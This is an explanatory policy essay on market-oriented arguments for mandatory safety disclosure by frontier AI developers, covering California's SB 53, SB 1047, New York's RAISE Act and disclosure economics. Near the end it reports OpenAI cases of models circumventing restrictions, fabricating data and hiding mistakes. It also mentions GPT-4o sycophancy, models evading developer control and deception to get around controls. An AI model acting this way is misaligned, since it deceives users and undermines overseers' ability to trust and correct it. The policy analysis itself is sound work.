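# Market-oriented arguments for mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers

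## What would frontier AI developers have to disclose, and to whom?

In AI policy, mandatory disclosure legally requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish or report what they know about the models' dangers and what they do to control them. California enacted the first state law of this kind in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York, Illinois and the European Union now have their own rules, but members of Congress have so far only drafted bills. Many supporters of disclosure also want heavier regulation, but a smaller group supports disclosure while opposing most AI regulation. They argue that developers know far more than the public, that a duty to publish restricts firms less than other rules do, and that governments cannot judge whether to regulate further until they can see what firms are building.

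### The companies and the risks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check themselves, and most have based it on computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers any general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The act also sets a revenue threshold, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year (AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only companies above both thresholds have the heaviest duties.

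California's SB 53 covers few companies. Training frontier models costs so much that a small number of large technology companies dominate the market, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the act's computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers were expected to cross it soon.

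Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models fell below the computing-power threshold in 2025. US government testers had nevertheless found those models far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend whether to change the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

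The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, lost jobs and harm to a single user. It also excludes help that consists of information already available elsewhere in much the same form.

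### What the public would see

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under SB 53 every large frontier developer must post one on its website. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as potentially catastrophic, and the protections it then applies
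- its use of outside testers
- its security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model
- its response to safety incidents
- its handling of risks from models that only its own staff use

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

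California leaves the content of the policy to the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill, SB 53, prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A framework with lax thresholds could satisfy the act if the developer published and followed it. SB 53 still goes a step beyond pure disclosure, because a developer that breaches its own framework violates the act.

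Unlike a framework, which sets out general policy, a transparency report covers one model. Developers usually call it a system card or model card. Any frontier developer, large or not, must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller firm's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It has to publish only summaries, and it can include them in a system card that it would have published anyway.

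AGORA's text of the act lets developers redact parts of these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What only officials would see

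A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders. It may use a powerful model internally for months before that, and in that time the model could escape its monitoring or help an employee do harm. SB 53 covers this period by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

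All frontier developers, including those below the revenue line, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, so outsiders may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them.

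The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts, even if the only damage is to property. A model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls is the only category that requires no actual harm, but it must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a leading model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until someone was hurt. Singer and Phillips-Robins observed that the high bar lightens the burden on companies but may also leave governments less able to prepare for future harms.

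Developers write all of these documents themselves, which is one reason disclosure laws often protect whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not prevent them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The protection does not cover reports to journalists, and legislators removed contractors from it before passing the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment, the developer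 has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. The penalties apply only to large developers and cover missing documents, unreported incidents, breaches of the framework and materially false statements about risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

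### Two documents that California does not require

Proposals for disclosure often include a model specification, a document in which a developer states how it intends a model to behave and which instructions take priority, for example when a user asks for something the developer has forbidden. Readers can compare the specification with what the model actually does to tell a malfunction from a deliberate choice. SB 53 requires a statement of intended uses and general restrictions, which is much less than a model specification.

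A safety case is more demanding. It is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a model will not cause a catastrophe. If a developer claims that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the safety case would have to show that the model failed relevant tests, that the testers tried hard to draw out its best performance, and that a user could not cheaply retrain it to do better. A critic, or a regulator if the law sends the document to one, can then challenge the weakest step. California's act requires developers to describe how they review, before a release, whether their protections are adequate, but it does not require them to argue that the protections are adequate.

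### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, and requires nearly the same documents. It shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services listing their ownership and contacts, and pay the costs of the office that oversees them. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act lets the department write further rules and contains no whistleblower protections. An Illinois law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027 adds independent audits, according to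 The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The European Union's AI Act began to apply duties to providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and providers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to regulators. In a comparison of nine frameworks, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and cover additional risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. It is less certain how much the rules bring to light. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes some underreporting at least partly to doubt about which incidents count.

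### How disclosure differs from other rules

Licensing would require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model. A safety standard would set a minimum level of protection for every covered model, regardless of the developer's own framework. Liability would make a developer pay for harm after it happens.

*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom of California unveiled on November 18, 2026. Under them, the state would write baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have authority to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. SB 53 gives officials none of these powers. New York's registration rule comes closer to licensing, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state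 without a current filing. However, the filing described in the statute identifies the company and its owners, and the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe.

### Market-oriented analysts and the presumption against regulation

In this debate, a market-oriented analyst is a policy writer who puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes regulation. The group includes libertarians, conservatives and some people who would reject both labels. Its members share that starting point, so a company does not belong merely because it lobbies against a rule that would cost it money.

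In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that has long supported free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the political right, served on the advisory group for *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on how to put SB 53 into practice. Ball has since joined OpenAI, a company that these laws cover.

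Market-oriented analysts normally oppose rules of this kind, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Officials know less about a product than the firms that make it, and in a young industry nobody knows which designs will turn out well, so a rule may write an early guess into law. Compliance also has fixed costs that a company with a large legal department can easily absorb but a new competitor may not be able to, which is why established firms sometimes welcome regulation. Regulators err towards refusal because they are blamed for letting a harmful product through, while hardly anyone notices a useful product that never appeared. Finally, these analysts point to existing remedies: customers can leave, injured people can sue, and prosecutors can pursue fraud.

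To overcome the presumption, someone who proposes a rule has to identify a harm that competition, contracts and courts will not deal with, and then show that the rule would do enough good to outweigh its drawbacks. A disclosure law must pass this test too, even though it is milder than a licence. Writing reports takes engineers away from other work, a published test result may help a rival or an attacker, and an office that collects documents can later ask for more of them. New York's office will have rulemaking power from the start, and the companies it oversees will fund its budget.

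## How did opponents of AI regulation come to propose disclosure rules?

Disclosure entered the debate as part of a much stronger bill, California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Sixteen days later, Dean Ball, one of the bill's best-known critics, published a plan for disclosure with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported the bill.

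### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded the computing threshold later used in SB 53, according to the text Ball quoted in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The final version also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, described developers' duties under the final bill on the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Before training, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparable. At both stages,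 it had to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm.

The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and, according to AGORA's summary, to report incidents within 72 hours. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation before anyone was hurt, which is why Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor hosting the podcast, likened the core of the bill to a negligence law that the state could enforce preemptively.

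SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish their safety protocols, with redactions. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who defended the bill, summarized it as a duty to create, publish and abide by safety protocols of the developer's own choosing. Critics focused on the liability provisions instead. Both readings fit the text, and the burden on developers would have depended largely on how courts interpreted "reasonable care".

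### Why market-oriented analysts fought it

Ball criticized the earliest version of the California bill in an email, which the blog Marginal Revolution published in April 2024 as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. That version required developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. Ball argued that nobody can guarantee how people will use a general-purpose tool, and asked whether Apple's founders would have signed such a promise about their first computers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, likewise called the standard impossibly high.

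Wiener later softened the bill. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" with the duty of reasonable care, and he adopted many of the changes requested by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which had offered its support only if he amended the bill. Ball still opposed it. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, on Hyperdimensional, he made three main objections:

- The new regulator would lack expertise, and would face political pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers.
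- The bill enforced safety standards that did not yet exist. It counted precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, but users could already trick nearly any model into giving something of the kind, and courts would have to decide how precise was too precise.
- Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, would be liable for changes that they could neither see nor reverse.

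Supporters disputed the claim about open models. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, written about the original bill, argued that it covered no existing open model and would not cover most future ones. Ball acknowledged on the podcast that the drafters had dropped the shutdown requirement for open models. But he was worried about the most capable open models three or four years later, so counting the models available in 2024 could not resolve his concern.

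His opposition was also conditional. He wrote that if AI became dangerous enough, a law like SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He did not think anyone had shown that AI was that dangerous, and he thought policy should react to known facts rather than guesses. This position leads fairly directly to disclosure, because AI companies held most of the relevant facts and were publishing less of their research than before.

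Before Ball proposed disclosure rules, he worked with the lawyer Van Lindberg and the writer of the newsletter From the New World to draft a federal bill that would forbid state laws like SB 1047. Under the draft, courts would presume that a person who misused a model was responsible for the harm. The developer would share or take over responsibility if the user could show that the model itself had failed. States could still make their own rules on fraud, deepfakes and particular industries such as medicine. The bill's announcement did not mention a duty to disclose. Ball's 2025 draft statute combined disclosure with limits on state law.

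### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

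Rozenshtein found the veto message puzzling, because a concern about smaller models is a reason to regulate more models. Wiener complained in a California State Senate press release that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions.

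Five days after the veto, on the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball said which parts of SB 1047 he would keep. He called publishing safety plans a good idea for the industry, and thought whistleblower protections and perhaps audits could also work if legislators separated them from the rest of the bill. He preferred a federal law. He said the whole dispute had depended on how capable future models would become, and that people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta knew far more about that than he did. Frazier, who also had doubts about SB 1047, wanted Congress to begin with a hotline for company employees to report safety concerns.

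### The Ball and Kokotajlo article

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years on forecasts and policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He left in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. In a joint interview with Ball on The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he said he had refused to sign exit papers that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI, although this put his vested shares at risk. The host, Nathan Labenz, said the shares were worth millions of dollars. After a public outcry, OpenAI changed its policy and Kokotajlo kept them.

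He and Ball published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME on October 15, 2024. Both were unsure whether AI would matter about as much as word processing or surpass human beings. The leading companies said that democratic deliberation should set AI policy, but the two argued that the public could not deliberate about systems it knew nothing about. An uninformed public might pass "clueless laws" that did harm, or do nothing when some response was needed. Developers might even build world-changing systems in near secrecy, with only a few companies and the top of the American government knowing about them.

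This argument applies whether the reader expects too much regulation or too little, which helps explain how two people who disagreed about SB 1047 could both sign it. They proposed four measures.

| Measure | What the developer would do | What the proposal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Inform the public when it first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one | How it achieved the capability, and possibly the company's name |
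| Training goals | Publish a model specification or similar document | Any rule about what the goals should be |
| Safety cases | Publish its reasons for thinking that a model will follow its intended goals, or at least won't cause a catastrophe | Approval by a regulator, and sensitive details, which it could redact |
| Whistleblower protection | Accept legal protection for employees who report violations of law or extreme risks | A right to reveal company secrets to the public |

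The article left open whether these measures should be legal duties or voluntary commitments. Its proposal was therefore weaker than mandatory disclosure, although both authors were willing to write the measures into law.

Announcements of new capabilities would have given the public a warning before product launch that California's SB 53 still does not require. But each company would set its own threshold for an announcement, and a company without a safety plan would have nothing to measure its capabilities against. In the interview, Ball closed that gap by adding a requirement that every developer publish a safety plan. The article suggested that the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Anonymity would protect the company's competitive position, but outsiders would not know which company to question.

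One argument for publishing training goals was that outsiders could spot problems in the instructions, allowing developers to fix them sooner. Kokotajlo was more concerned about hidden loyalties. A chatbot follows its developer's instructions first, then those of the business that built the app, and then the user's. Users often cannot see the first two sets. He thought this was harmless in 2024 but would be frightening once everyone relied on AGI for advice. Labenz pointed out that a company could avoid disclosure by training its model to maximize users' ratings and never writing a specification. Ball doubted that a modest disclosure duty would lead companies to do that.

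Ball and Kokotajlo meant different things by a safety case. Ball meant an explanation of why a particular model complied with the company's own safety plan, which would be easy to write if the plan was lax. Kokotajlo wanted the safety case to address the dangers that outsiders feared. He thought one paragraph would be enough for GPT-4, which he considered too weak to take over anything, but that the public would demand more as models improved. Other industries hold safety cases to stricter rules, and Kokotajlo said critics had accused him of using the term for something too lax.

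Ball considered whistleblower protection the one indispensable measure, because the plan had no government audits or investigations to catch a company that lied. He and Kokotajlo started from the protections in SB 1047's final text. They wanted employees to take their evidence privately to the government, since proving a claim might reveal trade secrets. Labenz objected that a company could get rid of likely whistleblowers or keep information from them. Ball answered that perhaps 250 people in the field really mattered, and that he was betting on enough of them being both honest and too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo agreed that the protections might fail in the way Labenz described. This is a weak basis for enforcement, and audits would have made the plan less dependent on a few people's courage.

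### What each side conceded

Ball conceded more than his opposition to SB 1047 would suggest. He thought the leading companies were fairly responsible, but said his hunch about OpenAI's culture should not decide policy. He also accepted that companies have an incentive to treat alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) as a problem they can fix along the way, whether or not they can. He shared Kokotajlo's fear that a few institutions might control the most powerful AI, which was also why he had defended open models.

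He wanted the industry largely to govern itself for the next few years, with help from private institutions such as insurers and independent testers, and did not concede that government should supervise development. He predicted that officials would make sure AI never said anything offensive but neglect the serious dangers. After a period in government, he still held, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", though he called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat.

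Like SB 1047's supporters, Kokotajlo still wanted rules that moved decisions about frontier AI from companies to the government and the public, and he wanted outsiders to inspect models during training. But he conceded that if the law could mandate only one thing, it should be transparency, because an informed society could write more competent rules later. He also admitted that governments had botched many things and said he would welcome a better option. Ball could accept disclosure as a substitute for regulation for at least several years, while Kokotajlo accepted it as preparation for regulation. The article did not say what company disclosures should change either man's mind.

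### Anthropic's proposal and SB 53

In 2025 voluntary commitments became harder to rely on. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The article reported support for more openness from people who agreed on little else, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns of severe AI risks, and Gary Marcus, who is usually skeptical of such warnings. They did not share a detailed plan, and Marcus had called for independent oversight, which goes beyond publication.

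The AI company Anthropic proposed the more detailed plan in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published on July 7, 2025. Federal, state or international lawmakers could adopt it. Covered developers would publish a "secure development framework" explaining how they assess and reduce risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. They would also certify that they were following the framework and publish a system card with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic expected existing whistleblower laws to protect employees who reported such lies, so it did not propose new ones.

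Anthropic wanted to exempt smaller developers, and suggested as example cutoffs about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold much. Such a laboratory is exempt from the heaviest duties under SB 53, because those depend on revenue.

A market-oriented analyst would accept much of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would do harm because testing methods go out of date within months, and that disclosure would give policymakers evidence about whether they needed to do more. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It already published a safety policy and system cards, so the duties would have required little extra work from it, while a law would have stopped its rivals from withdrawing their own. The plan was also narrower than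 Ball and Kokotajlo's, since it didn't require developers to announce capabilities during development or to publish a model specification or a safety case.

California took a similar course. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favored a "trust, but verify" approach, according to the California State Senate. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that legislators also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Technology companies still complained, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a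 safety agreement with a federal agency.

This time Ball did not oppose the bill. He told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would do little for the average American's trust in AI companies, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", particularly without coherent federal leadership. Newsom signed the bill that September.

### Who employed the authors

Ball directed a program on state and local government at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, before he joined the Mercatus Center at George Mason University in 2024, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute. He was a research fellow at Mercatus, a free-market research center, when he wrote the TIME article. Kokotajlo was by then executive director of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

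In 2025 Ball was a senior policy advisor on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Berruezo, 2026, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*). He co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026). By early September 2025 he had left for the Foundation for American Innovation, so he was at a think tank again when he commented on SB 53.

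Ball joined OpenAI on July 6, 2026. He announced in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would head Strategic Futures, a new team that works on the company's internal governance and public policy, including proposals for legislation. He reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and remains a nonresident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, though he might be unable to discuss lawsuits or confidential plans. Posts on the team's own blog also carry a disclaimer. Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* (August 20, 2026), for example, gives his views and not necessarily the company's.

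His case for disclosure therefore predates the job by almost two years, as does his fairly favorable view of OpenAI.

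## Why would the market not reveal this information by itself?

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to publish facts that outsiders could not otherwise learn. A market-oriented analyst would ask why developers need pressure to do so, since a company with an unusually safe model should gain customers by proving it. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, and their answer depends on several conditions, only some of which frontier AI meets.

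### How hidden quality discourages careful work

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows much more than the other. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how much this can damage a market. Sellers know which cars are sound but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less, until perhaps only bad cars remain.

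Unlike the owner of a used car, who can do little about its quality, an AI developer chooses how careful to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful safety work on a new model costs $200 million, and that buyers would together pay $300 million more for the model if they could verify the work. The work is worth doing, because buyers value it at $100 million more than it costs. But buyers can't verify it and know only that one developer in three is careful, so they pay a third of $300 million, or $100 million extra, for any developer's model. A careful developer spends $200 million to earn that $100 million, while a careless one earns the same amount without doing the work. Careful developers therefore stop doing it, and once buyers realize that nobody is careful, they stop paying extra.

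No one in this example lied, and the buyers were willing to pay for safety. Catastrophic risk is a harder case because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

### Why silence can give a firm away

Free-market economists reply that a careful developer won't accept this loss if it can prove what it has done. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning in separate papers in 1981. Suppose three firms sell products with qualities of 90, 60 and 30, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each firm can prove its quality for free. If all three stay silent, buyers expect the average, 60, so the best firm proves its quality and earns 90. Buyers then know that a silent firm is one of the other two, so they pay it only 45. The middle firm can earn 60 by proving its quality, so it does too. That leaves one silent firm, and buyers know that its quality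 is 30. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers learn the quality of all three products without a disclosure law, even if the worst firm stays silent.

The result changes if disclosure is expensive. Suppose it costs 20. The best firm still discloses, because it keeps 70 of its 90, which is more than it could earn by staying silent. The middle firm would keep only 40, less than the 45 it earns by staying silent, so it doesn't disclose. Buyers then can't tell it from the worst firm, so they undervalue the middle firm by 15 and overvalue the worst by the same amount.

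The two firms' silence doesn't by itself justify a law forcing them to disclose. Buyers already pay them the right price on average, so a mandate would cost another 40 and only move 15 from one firm to the other. Disclosure is worth its cost only if it changes someone's behavior. In the safety example it would, because a developer that could prove it was careful would have a reason to be careful. It would earn $300 million from work costing $200 million, so it could afford to spend up to $100 million on proof. A system card surely costs far less than that to write, so if publishing one were enough to convince buyers, careful developers would do it without a law.

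### Does unravelling work for frontier AI?

Unravelling requires that:

- a firm can prove what it discloses, or expects punishment if it lies
- disclosure is cheap
- buyers notice silence and assume the worst
- buyers know that the firm has the information
- buyers agree on what counts as better, and will pay more for it

Proof is the hardest of these for AI developers. If a developer reports that its model failed a test of bioweapons knowledge, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have tried very hard. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Even honest results can be hard to interpret. An independent analyst who read OpenAI's biological-risk results for its o1-preview model could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell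 either.

The cost of writing a report is unlikely to stop a large developer from disclosing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one, although small open-source teams had. They reviewed five summaries from other developers and gave four of them a passing grade. They attributed the industry's growing secrecy to competition and fear of liability. Losing business or a lawsuit would cost a developer much more than the few weeks of staff time needed to write a report. Copyright lawsuits make training data a special case, but a published safety problem could also help someone sue.

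Buyers' skepticism probably varies a great deal. A bank's technology department may ask for safety results, but few people choosing a chatbot are likely to look for a system card or notice that one is missing. Unravelling depends on buyers treating silence as a sign of low quality. If they instead assume that a silent firm is average, the firm of quality 30 can sell its product as a 60 and has no reason to disclose.

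Buyers may also doubt that a silent firm has anything to report. For weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders did not know whether the company had run any safety tests on it. Developers also do not always know about their own models' faults. OpenAI's testing failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Because an honest company can be silent out of ignorance, a dishonest one can hide a fault by pretending not to know about it.

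A mandate will help only if it changes some of these conditions. Developers would not need a law if they could easily prove they were careful. If nobody could check their claims, compulsory reports would be no more believable than voluntary ones. Penalties for false statements, which SB 53 includes, make reports more credible, and a fixed deadline makes a missing report easy to notice. But a law that requires developers to publish results without specifying which tests to run gives them a reason to avoid tests whose results they might regret.

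### What developers published without being forced

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest measure of what companies choose to reveal about their foundation models, also called general-purpose models. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. The scores mostly reflect voluntary choices, since the researchers finished before California's law took effect and thought that EU rules had so far had little influence.

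The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven wrote reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, and these changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Two other changes are better evidence that companies had become less open. Only half as many companies agreed to write reports as in 2024, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the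 computing power and energy it used for training, as it had the year before.

Many of the indicators, such as those on water consumption and the pay of people who label training data, have little to do with catastrophe. The scores for risks and safeguards are more relevant, and they differed widely among six large American developers that Wan and colleagues assessed.

| Developer | Risk test results published at release | Risk indicators met, out of 5 | Safeguard indicators met, out of 5 |
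|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| Amazon | No | 2 | 3 |
| Google | No | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | No | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 0 |

This looks somewhat like the example with costly disclosure, in which some firms disclose and others stay silent to avoid the cost. But the index measures openness, not safety, so it can't show whether the companies that disclosed less had more to hide. It also doesn't show whether they lost customers.

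Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, while four published risk results when the model came out. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues attributed the gap to incentives, because capability scores help to sell a model while risk results may invite lawsuits. The gap is a serious problem for the view that competition will bring out safety information, since the companies had the staff, website and audience to publish both kinds of results.

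The index also contains evidence for the free-market side. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask questions. IBM advertises its openness to such customers. However, the top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, were not building frontier models. IBM estimated that its model had cost about $10 million and Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million for its own, both well below SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million. The index therefore shows that informed customers can encourage disclosure, but not that they have done so where the risks are greatest.

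### Late and missing reports

Google delayed its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, even though both companies had made public promises. Google had told the Biden White House that it would publish a report for every significant new model. Some people argued that Google had kept this promise, because it did not require the report to come out with the model. Without a deadline, a buyer who wants to treat a missing report as a warning can't tell when the report is overdue.

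According to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*, a Russian-language report from September 2026, OpenAI described six cases from the previous six months in which its models had behaved unpredictably or worryingly. Some had looked for ways around ordinary restrictions, made up data or concealed mistakes. OpenAI admitted that it had disclosed such cases only occasionally, and less often than it should have. It promised to report them systematically, even when their importance was unclear, and noted that the industry had no common standard for doing so. The company acted voluntarily, but after several serious incidents had drawn attention to its models.

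Chinese developers have no legal duty to publish tests of their models' dangerous capabilities, and they have published very little. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, including nine by the launch date. They may have run tests privately. The count also includes older models and isn't limited to frontier ones, and SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American companies. But the review found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

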